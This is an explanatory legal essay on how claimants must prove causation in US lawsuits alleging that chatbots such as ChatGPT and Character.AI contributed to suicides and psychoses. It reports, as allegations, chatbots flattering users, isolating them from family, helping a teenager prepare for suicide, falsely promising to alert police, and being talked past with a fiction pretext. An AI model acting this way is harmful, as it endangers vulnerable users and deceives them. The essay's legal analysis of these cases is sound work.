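# Proving that a chatbot caused harm: but-for and substantial factor tests in tort law

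## What a claimant must prove, and why long conversations make it hard

Tort law lets one person recover money from another for a civil wrong, such as careless driving or the sale of a dangerous machine. The claimant must prove causation, the link between the defendant's wrongful conduct and the injury. Since October 2024, families and former users in the United States have sued chatbot companies, alleging that weeks or months of dialogue led to a suicide, a psychosis or a killing. The main defendants are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with simulated characters, some borrowed from television.

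Lawyers expect causation to be the hard part of these cases. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a commentary on a University of Minnesota law journal site, causation will probably decide the negligence and wrongful death claims, and the outcome will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Courts developed the rules for proving causation long ago, in cases about poisonings, road accidents and medical mistakes, where the wrongful act usually has a time and a place.

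### The elements of a claim

Most of the suits plead both negligence and strict product liability. In negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law gives compensation. In strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. A maker can be liable without having been careless, but only for harm the defect caused. Statutes also let the relatives or estate of someone who has died sue for wrongful death, and there the claimant must prove that an underlying wrong caused the death.

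"Cause" can mean two things here, and the old phrase "proximate cause" has blurred them. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if it in fact contributed to the harm. Scope of liability, the modern name for proximate cause, is the legal limit on which of those harms a defendant is liable for, and courts usually set it by foreseeability. Suppose a driver speeds through a town and a rotten tree falls on the car, injuring a passenger. The car would have been streets away at a lawful speed, so the speeding is a factual cause of the injury. But speeding is not wrongful because of the danger of falling trees, so most courts would hold that the injury is outside the scope of the driver's liability. A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and defendants in the chatbot cases can argue that the user's own act was one.

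A claimant has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the harm would not have happened without the wrongful conduct. If the jury puts *p* at 0.55, it treats factual cause as proved, and the claimant can recover for the whole harm, less any reduction for the claimant's own fault. At 0.45 the claimant recovers nothing. A claimant can therefore win despite considerable doubt about the cause, but a small difference in *p* near 0.5 can decide the whole claim, and *p* can easily be that close when a death has several plausible explanations.

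### The but-for test

The ordinary test of factual cause is the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The standard teaching example is an English case, *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. On 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen came to a London hospital and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not see them, but told the nurse by telephone that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued.

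The hospital won even though it had fallen below the standard of care. The judge found that even if the doctor had admitted Barnett, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time, so the failure to treat him did not cause his death.

To decide whether the careless telephone call caused Barnett's death, the judge had to construct a counterfactual, an imagined course of events without the wrongful conduct. He replaced the call with a proper examination and kept everything else the same, including the hospital and the arsenic. This was easy because the imagined events were brief and depended mostly on chemistry. In a chatbot case, even what should replace the wrongful conduct is disputed.

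A but-for cause need not be the only one. If the antidote could have worked in time, the poison and the doctor's neglect would both have been causes of Barnett's death, because removing either would have saved him. A company therefore gains little by proving that a user was already ill or unhappy. It has to persuade the jury that this would have led to the same harm without the company's wrong, or at least prevent the claimant from proving that it probably would not have. Courts also use the term "substantial factor" for a contribution to the harm that is more than remote or trivial. In California, a substantial factor must normally also be a but-for cause.

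### General and specific causation

Courts divide factual cause into two parts when it is uncertain whether something is dangerous, as with a new drug or an industrial chemical. General causation is whether the thing can cause this kind of harm in people at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. In *Barnett*, nobody needed to prove general causation because arsenic was already known to kill.

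The chatbot suits raise both general and specific causation. In a petition in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for seven sets of claimants asserted that ChatGPT and similar systems "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". That is a claim of general causation, which calls for scientific evidence about many people. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, wrote about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. It said that he was healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation had found no family or emotional cause for his death. These allegations concern specific causation, and they try to rule out explanations other than his conversations with ChatGPT.

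A claimant who proves general causation must still prove that the product caused the harm in the particular case. Suppose that 2 people in every 10,000 develop a certain illness each year, and that among users of some drug the figure is 3. If the drug accounts for the difference, it can cause the illness. But two of every three users who fall ill would have fallen ill without it. On that evidence alone, the chance that the drug caused any one user's illness is a third, well short of the balance of probabilities. The claimant would also need evidence particular to the patient. One way to provide it is to rule out other causes, as was attempted in the Habib suit, but this is only as reliable as the list of alternatives, and investigators can miss a cause of a suicide.

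### What a long conversation does to the test

The facts that Megan Garcia alleged about her son, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set them out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), illustrate the difficulty. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked with several characters, including a teacher and a supposed therapist, but mostly with figures from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and left the school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters, and died by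 suicide.

That is more than ten months of dialogue, and the conversations in such cases can run to thousands of exchanges. It is hard to believe that removing a single reply from, say, the previous October would have changed events, because the next day's conversation would have supplied something much like it. Nearly every message fails the but-for test when taken alone, even if the conversation as a whole made the difference. The ten months contain no single act to test, like the doctor's telephone call in *Barnett*, except perhaps the final exchange, and a defendant can answer that the user had already made up his mind by then.

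Claimants mostly respond by challenging the chatbot's design rather than particular sentences. In the San Francisco petition, the lawyers listed a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability, a habit of prolonging the conversation, and "sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to mirror and affirm what the user feels. A design feature is present throughout the conversation, which makes it a more stable basis for the causation test. But the claimant must then show that the feature produced the replies, as well as that the replies produced the harm. An engineer could trace ordinary software's output to an instruction in the program, but no programmer wrote a language model's responses, which it learns from vast amounts of text. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei,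 head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers have no precise idea why a model "chooses certain words over others". The article suggests that, for this reason, the usual analysis of defective design may fit such products badly.

The user's own part in the dialogue also makes causation hard to prove. On Character.AI, a user could create a character by entering a name and description, and could adopt a "persona" that changed how characters responded. Sewell used several personas, and the court noted, from the complaint, that the degree of influence a persona had was uncertain. The difficulty arises even without personas, because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. What the user wrote yesterday is among the causes of what the system writes today, which in turn affects what the user writes next. If the system had given a different fortieth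 reply, the user might have sent a different forty-first message, and everything after that could have changed too. The counterfactual is therefore a whole conversation that never took place, not the real one with a line removed. Unlike the arsenic, which would have acted on Barnett in the same way whatever the doctor told him, a teenager might act differently if the chatbot's replies were different.

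Other causes are at work over the same period. In *Garcia* there was a diagnosed disorder, trouble at school, the confiscated phone, and whatever the therapist had seen in his social media use. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the death of a 16-year-old in California, OpenAI replied that the boy had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Such facts are hard to interpret, partly because cause and effect could run in either direction. A boy may withdraw from his friends because a chatbot has absorbed him, or he may turn to the chatbot because he has already withdrawn. Quite possibly both happen, each making the other worse. The dates help somewhat. Garcia described a change that followed the first use of the app, and if the evidence supported that, it would count against the idea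 that the withdrawal came first. It would not rule out another cause that began in the same months.

Some cases are less diffuse. Habib's father told reporters that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family alleges that the chatbot introduced existential ideas unprompted. If the record supports that, a jury would have a narrow theme and a short period to consider, and it would be harder to argue that Habib steered the conversation himself. The jury would still have to decide what he would have read, thought and done without the chatbot.

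### Where the litigation stands

No ruling or verdict on causation in a chatbot case was known as of early December 2026. The most detailed decision is still *Garcia*, which Judge Anne Conway signed in May 2025. It concerned only whether the suit could go forward after the defendants moved to dismiss. At that stage, a federal court must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide whether they make a plausible case, so Garcia did not yet have to prove anything.

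Conway let most of the claims proceed. She rejected Garcia's argument that Character Technologies owed a duty because of its control over the app, but found that the defendants owed a duty because, by releasing Character.AI to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Foreseeing a general risk of this kind is enough for duty, but it does not decide whether this particular death was within the scope of liability. She also held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed in it, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

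Causation came up directly only in the failure-to-warn claim. In Florida, a claimant who did not read a warning, or who already knew of the danger, cannot show that a missing or inadequate warning was the proximate cause of the injury. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged any practice of monitoring her son's use of technology or reading warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to allege this. It was enough that Garcia had pleaded that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. This but-for allegation is fairly manageable to prove because it concerns a parent's decision, and the parent can testify about it. The court did not need to examine whether Sewell would then have lived.

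The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not rule on whether the app had in fact contributed to Sewell's death or on whether his own act was a superseding cause. Elsewhere in the order, Conway did write that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but she was explaining why the app counted as a product and reasoning from allegations that she had to accept.

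The court will probably never rule on causation in Garcia's case. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached a settlement with the defendants, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) listed causation among the questions that such settlements leave open, and thought that courts would have to decide it case by case because so many factors influence suicide.

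In November 2025 two groups that act for claimants, the Social Media Victims Law Center and what is now Tech Justice Law, filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They then asked for coordination, a procedure that brings related cases from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raine family and First County Bank, the claimant in another suit, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases from four counties, recommended San Francisco as the site, and stayed all the cases until a judge was in place to manage them. The combined proceeding is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, or the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

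Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, and by then the litigation also named Microsoft as a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in October, including the Habib case. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News, most of them alleging strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

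Coordinating the cases saves work on the issues they share. The lawyers who asked for coordination stressed that the claims involved the same product and even the same version of it, so many claimants can use the same evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested that version, and the same science on general causation. But each family will still have to prove specific causation from its own records and witnesses.

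The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", which would take it outside strict product liability, while the families point to design choices that they say are product defects. Courts have divided on the same question about social media platforms, according to National Law Review. If OpenAI wins that argument, the negligence claims remain, and they also require proof of causation.

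In 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to delay a case against OpenAI over a murder and suicide while a similar one was pending in state court, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling dealt with the overlap between the cases, not with causation. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

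The closest a jury has come to answering this question is in a social media case. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*. Evidently, jurors will sometimes attribute a slow psychological injury to the design of a digital service. That claimant was alive, as are Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in October over psychoses from which they are now recovering. Hill and Works can at least tell a jury what they believed at the time and what might have changed their minds, whereas in the suicide cases the person who could best have answered those questions is dead.

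## The claimants' view: the chatbot was a substantial factor

The claimants argue that a chatbot was a substantial factor in a death, not that it was the only cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 California Supreme Court decision, for this test. The claimants must normally meet the but-for test as well. They say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win a user's trust and hold his attention, that this drew him away from people who might have helped, and that nothing in the system stopped the conversation when he was in danger.

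The fullest version of the argument is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The Raines' lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and the defects "a substantial factor in Adam's death". No court has tested these allegations, but the lawyers support them with long quotations from Adam's conversations. Later complaints are similar. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), for example, Kristie Carrier brings the same seven claims over the death of Alice Carrier.

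### Adam Raine's conversations, step by step

Adam, who was 16 when he died, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and about which degree would lead to medical school. The lawyers use these months to portray him as a hopeful boy who came to the product for ordinary reasons. They blame a mild design choice, ChatGPT's tendency to praise him and offer to continue, for turning a homework tool into a habit. But homework questions are weak evidence of a teenager's state of mind before the habit formed, and in April 2025 Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

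In late autumn Adam told ChatGPT that he felt lonely and had no happiness, and later that his dog and his grandmother had died and he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more. The lawyers blame its memory, which OpenAI turned on by default and which stored his beliefs and preferences to shape later replies. They also blame the warmth of its replies, which used "I" and expressed sympathy. They cite both features to show that he came to trust ChatGPT as a confidant, so that its later words carried weight with him. Some evidence of this trust comes from March, when he told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts. Earlier he had written that he lived for his family, which helps his parents' case because it suggests a bond that the chatbot could weaken.

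The claimants' lawyers argue that ChatGPT took the place of people who would have protected Adam. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. The lawyers attribute such replies to sycophancy and to the product's constant availability. They add that his use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. A jury can read the reply about his brother, but it will need his family's testimony to decide whether and when he withdrew from them.

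Adam first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in December 2024, and by January the conversations had turned to methods. The lawyers blame this shift on changes to OpenAI's rules for the model, an allegation the family added in October 2025, Futurism reported. Under the company's 2022 guidelines, the system had to refuse self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the version Adam used, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with a document called the Model Spec. The system now had to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood", point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI also removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and placed it in a section about taking extra care. According to the lawyers, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more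 than 300 in April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

The claimants cite the rule changes to prove that OpenAI let the dangerous conversations happen, but the dates support only part of this argument. Talk of methods began before the February revision, so the revision cannot have started it, though it may have made it worse. The May 2024 change came before Adam was a regular user, so nobody can compare his behaviour under the old and new rules. His growing use might also have been a symptom of a worsening crisis. ChatGPT also resisted on one occasion and gave him crisis resources, and he got an answer by writing that he was building a character. The claimants' lawyers point out that ChatGPT had already offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that OpenAI had instructed it to assume good intentions.

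The allegations about disclosure help the family most. In late March, after several suicide attempts, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The family's lawyers blame a design that favoured engagement over safety, and use the exchange to argue that ChatGPT closed off a chance of rescue. It is the best but-for evidence in the complaint because Adam himself described what would have happened otherwise. But his plan still depended on somebody noticing, and by his own account he had tried to let his mother see an injury three days earlier and she had said nothing.

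In the early hours of 10 April 2025, ChatGPT told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. That night it helped him take alcohol from their cabinet without waking them, answered technical questions about the means he was preparing, and treated his wish to die as understandable. He died within hours. The lawyers use the lack of a forced stop, a design choice, to prove the last link, that ChatGPT helped him to act when it could have interrupted him. The close timing makes this link stronger than the earlier ones. Adam had also named 1 August as his date, so his parents could argue that without the last conversation he would have lived at least some months longer, and that someone might have reached him in that time. This is easier to prove than the claim that he would never have died by suicide, and it may be enough, since the law treats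 hastening a death as causing it.

### Why the lawyers blame the design

A chatbot's design affects the whole conversation, while a single reply is only one part of it, so the Raines' lawyers can ask a jury to imagine how seven months of conversation would have gone without that design.

Suing over the design as a whole can improve the family's odds. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had never come between him and his family, and also a 0.4 chance that he would have lived if it had refused to help on the last night. Neither failing alone meets the balance of probabilities. But if one defective design produced both, the jury has to ask whether he would have lived without either. If the two chances are independent, the answer is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64, and the family wins. They probably are not independent, because a boy determined enough to die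 despite his family's attention might also have been determined enough to get past a refusal. If they overlap completely, the figure stays at 0.4 and the family loses. The family therefore gains more from suing over the design when the two chances overlap less.

A design claim also gives the jury a specific alternative to consider. The Raines' lawyers rely on both of California's tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. They propose ChatGPT's earlier practice of refusing as the safer design. To show that refusing was still feasible, they point out that ChatGPT refused to supply the text of a copyrighted book and refused Adam's request for an image of a public figure.

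It is less clear how much difference the old rule would have made. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", so it would have applied to questions about methods. The lawyers read it as barring any discussion of suicide, but it might not have stopped a conversation about loneliness or the meaning of life. They also suggest that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, notified Adam's parents or directed him to human help. A message to his parents in March could have had a very different effect from a refusal that left him alone with the same thoughts.

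The choice also has a legal reason. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway distinguished defects in an app from ideas expressed in it. A complaint about memory or a missing stop is easier to present as a defect than a complaint about what the chatbot wrote.

The failure-to-warn claim depends on a parent's decision, as it did in *Garcia*. The Raines allege that a proper warning would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use. They also allege that a warning would have made Adam more sceptical, but this is harder to support because it requires guessing how a teenager would have reacted to an on-screen notice.

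Other allegations are better evidence of fault than of causation. According to the lawyers, Sam Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google by a day, and the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. A jury might well think that careless, but to prove that it caused Adam's death, his parents would have to show that longer testing would have found the problem and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. In the petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers listed four suits that accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proof of a violation would help to establish negligence, but the families would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

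### Shamblin, Enneking and Habib

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had finished a master's degree two months before he died in July 2025. He had used ChatGPT since October 2023, so his parents, in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), can compare how two versions of the product responded to the same user. When he asked in November 2023 how it was going, ChatGPT answered that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. When he mentioned overthinking in January 2024, it encouraged him to see a therapist. By December 2024 it was greeting him in slang with a nickname, and by May 2025 it was telling him it was proud of him.

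His parents allege that ChatGPT then turned him against them. When he described his panic at a call from his mother, it replied about old judgement and "eggshells", although they say he had never mentioned any trouble with his family. Landymore's *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* quoted another reply, about his mother's birthday, in which ChatGPT told him that he did not owe anyone his presence. On his last night he wrote for hours about his preparations. According to the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, ChatGPT mostly affirmed them, at one point writing "I'm not here to stop you", and first sent a crisis line number after about four and a half hours.

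The change of version comes closest to an experiment in these complaints, but much else had changed too. By the end of 2024 Shamblin was anxious and depressed, and a doctor had prescribed antidepressants. After graduating he was ashamed that he had not applied for jobs. He had also begun to write to ChatGPT in slang, and a chatbot tends to match its user's style. His parents say that he was spending unhealthy amounts of time on "AI products like, and including, ChatGPT", so they may have to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the other products. The last night is simpler because it was one conversation, hours long, with an adult who had announced what he was about to do. The jury would have to decide whether an early interruption would have saved him.

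Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* concerns a false promise as well as months of encouragement. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking that the company would pass on a detailed account of an imminent suicide plan so that police could intervene. On the day he died in August 2025, he spent hours giving such an account. The lawyers say that OpenAI had no system of human review and that nobody came. If the promise is in the record, the but-for comparison is fairly simple. Police might have arrived in time if a reviewer had seen his messages, or he might have called somebody himself if ChatGPT had answered truthfully. The lawyers take his messages as a cry for help. That is an inference, but he spent hours doing what he believed would bring the police, which is good evidence for it.

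*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the Habib suit among five private suits filed over two days in October. Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin both told ChatGPT about distress they already felt, whereas Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT caused Mathias Habib's despair by leading him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. If that is right, his family has no earlier suicidal thoughts to explain away. But the chatbot's messages can prove only that it raised these ideas, and the family must also show that he adopted them because of it. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, which is not much for so large a change of mind, though it also leaves fewer messages to dispute.

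Mathias's father also asks what purpose there is in letting a chatbot engage with children. He is proposing the simplest alternative, a product that does not converse with 15-year-olds. A jury would then have to decide whether Mathias would have reached the same despair without talking to the chatbot, and would not need to imagine a better conversation. The difficulty would be persuading the jury that letting a 15-year-old use the product was itself wrongful.

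### Which links the messages can prove

Some of the causal links alleged in *Raine* rest on saved chat messages. If the quotations are accurate, they show directly that ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother. Adam's own messages also show that he relied on it. After a suicide attempt in March, he referred back to what it had told him. This is direct evidence that its replies affected how he acted, but weaker evidence that they affected whether he acted. The claimants' lawyers chose the excerpts, and they concede that ChatGPT answered some of his explicit messages with gentle suggestions to seek help.

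The link from the design to the replies rests mostly on inference. The lawyers in *Raine v. OpenAI* find the same pattern in many of ChatGPT's answers, which acknowledged the feeling, offered reassurance and kept the conversation going, and they trace it to the Model Spec. The answers do resemble what the Model Spec prescribes, but under the same rules the system was also supposed to encourage users to seek support and avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", so the advice about his mother broke OpenAI's rules. If the model did not reliably follow the rules it had, the lawyers will need an engineer to explain why it would have followed a stricter one.

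OpenAI's own publications help the family but also complicate its theory. According to the family's lawyers, GPT-4o had a perfect score on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but succeeded only 73.5 percent of the time in longer dialogues. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The lawyers plead this deterioration as a defect, yet elsewhere they call it a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. The right comparison is with a system whose safeguards last through a long conversation if the fault is deterioration, or with one that refuses from the start if the fault is removing the rule. The lawyers have some reason to prefer the second comparison, because they say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, which deterioration cannot explain.

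Experts would also have to say when a forced stop would have taken effect. OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, but it gave his final photograph a self-harm score of zero. A stop that depended on that photograph would have failed, while one that considered the previous months might have ended the conversations in March.

After a refusal, Adam might have gone to his parents or looked for the same information elsewhere. Clinicians will have to address which he would have done, and OpenAI, which points to his long history of risk factors, will bring its own clinicians. The Raines' lawyers cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A distressed teenager might react differently to that referral than to the bare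 refusal of 2022. The family's expert will have to choose one of these two responses before estimating the chance that Adam would have lived.

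## The defence view: illness, circumstances and the user's choices were the cause

OpenAI filed its answer (its formal response) to the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. The company called Adam's death a tragedy and argued, as Bloomberg Law reported, that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT did not cause it.

The same day, OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and their lawyers had given Adam's account data to the Washington Post. These steps made the parents' excerpts easier for others to check, which counts slightly against the suggestion that they mislead.

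### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI argued in its answer that ChatGPT was not a factual cause of the death, that other things caused it, that Adam was at fault, and that he misused the product in ways the company could not foresee. A jury could accept one of these arguments without accepting the others, and each would affect the case differently.

If OpenAI's denial of factual cause succeeded, the whole claim would fail. OpenAI relies partly on risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that Adam told ChatGPT he had shown before using it. It also says the chatbot tried to help him, directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Calvert quotes the company as adding that its guardrails made ChatGPT "repeatedly refuse" many of his questions about self-harm.

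OpenAI can use the refusals and referrals to dispute but-for causation as well as to show that it took care. If Adam received refusals and more than 100 referrals and carried on regardless, OpenAI can argue that more of both, as his parents propose, would have changed nothing. This is probably the best argument in its answer.

This argument works less well against the parents' other proposals. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children's online safety, told Tuquero (2025) that mentioning a hotline while the conversation continues "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". Adam's response to such referrals is good evidence of how he would have responded to more of them, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or alerted his parents. His history can also be read in two ways. He had lived with suicidal thoughts for about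 five years, but the attempts his parents describe came in the months when he was using ChatGPT, which supports their case. OpenAI could reply that the risk of suicide rises during adolescence, so his survival to 15 is weak evidence of what would have happened at 16 without ChatGPT.

Both sides have counted words, but the totals prove little about causation. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint lists 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT, and 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems identified as self-harm content. The Washington Post (2025) counted 74 suicide warnings from ChatGPT and 243 mentions of one method. Some of the 1,275 mentions must come from referrals to the American crisis line, whose name includes the word "suicide". Equally, 100 referrals do not undo the effect of one reply that persuaded a boy not to confide in his mother.

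A single reply can also contain both a referral and harmful help. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT questions. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges. Its report, carried by PBS, found that the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. The researchers classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. Nobody came to harm in the tests, so they show how ChatGPT behaved but not how it affected a real user.

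OpenAI attributes Adam's death to his illness and to the people around him. In *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". It points out that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. But another cause helps OpenAI here only if it would have led to the death without ChatGPT, which is the same argument as its denial of factual cause.

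Blaming others also carries a risk for the company. Adam's parents can argue that if the signs were obvious to his family, they were at least as obvious to a company whose software had flagged 377 messages. The effect on the but-for test is harder to judge. ChatGPT's replies would matter more if nobody at home was responding, since it may then have been the only listener he had left, but its advice would matter less if his mother might have missed the signs whatever ChatGPT advised. The chats contain only Adam's account of how his family responded, and he was in no state to judge that fairly.

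The allegation that Adam was at fault, through a "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care", assumes for the sake of argument that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. Under comparative fault, a claimant's carelessness normally reduces the award but does not defeat the claim. OpenAI therefore argued conditionally that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Adam's misuse caused or contributed to the harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (2025). This is not an admission that ChatGPT was a cause. Defence lawyers commonly plead alternatives in this way because a defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to raise it.

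OpenAI bases its misuse defence on its terms of use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the alleged breaches: Adam lacked parental permission, used ChatGPT for suicide and self-harm, and bypassed its safety measures. Breaching the terms does not by itself cause harm, so the argument depends on foreseeability, since a manufacturer generally has to allow only for misuse it can foresee. If the defence succeeded, the death would fall outside the scope of OpenAI's liability even if ChatGPT was a factual cause.

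But OpenAI could hardly have failed to foresee conversations about suicide. It says it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help, and a company that forbids a use has usually foreseen it. The defence based on the parental permission rule is no stronger, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, five months after Adam died. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

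OpenAI has a stronger argument about the safeguards. Where Adam got an answer by pretending to write fiction, he was partly responsible for it, and the company can argue that a determined user will find a way around any refusal. That argument applies to some of his questions about methods, but not to the exchange about confiding in his mother, because he used no pretext there.

### Many causes, and how far the law should follow them

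In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, Jess Miers of the University of Akron and three other law scholars draw on suicide research to argue that suicide has no single cause. They say risk comes from a combination of individual, relational, communal and societal factors, such as childhood trauma, isolation, the loss of a relationship or lack of money. They apply this to Sewell Setzer, citing his mother's complaint and press reports that he was seriously short of sleep, anxious and withdrawn, and that the app promptly halted earlier conversations when he raised suicide. The scholars conclude that claims like his mother's are "a stretch" as a matter of legal doctrine.

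They also write, correctly, that "we don't and can't know for sure" why he died, but a civil claimant does not have to prove the cause with certainty. Listing many other causes also does not rule out the chatbot as one more. The scholars accept this, since they allow that a chatbot might in some situations satisfy the but-for test. They object instead on proximate cause, and think most of these claims fail because the link between the company's conduct and the death is too attenuated.

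The scholars' objection that the causal link is attenuated concerns the scope of liability, and it does not follow from the number of causes. A driver who hits a frail pedestrian on an icy road at night is one cause among several, but the link between the driving and the injury is still short. A link is attenuated by the distance between the conduct and the harm, and by the choices other people make in between. The objection therefore has some force against a claim that months of friendly conversation slowly drew a teenager away from his family, but less against the claim that a chatbot helped him prepare on the night he died. OpenAI could still argue against the second claim that his own act was a superseding cause. The halted conversations also complicate both sides' cases, because they show that Character.AI had a working safeguard and that stopping a conversation was technically possible.

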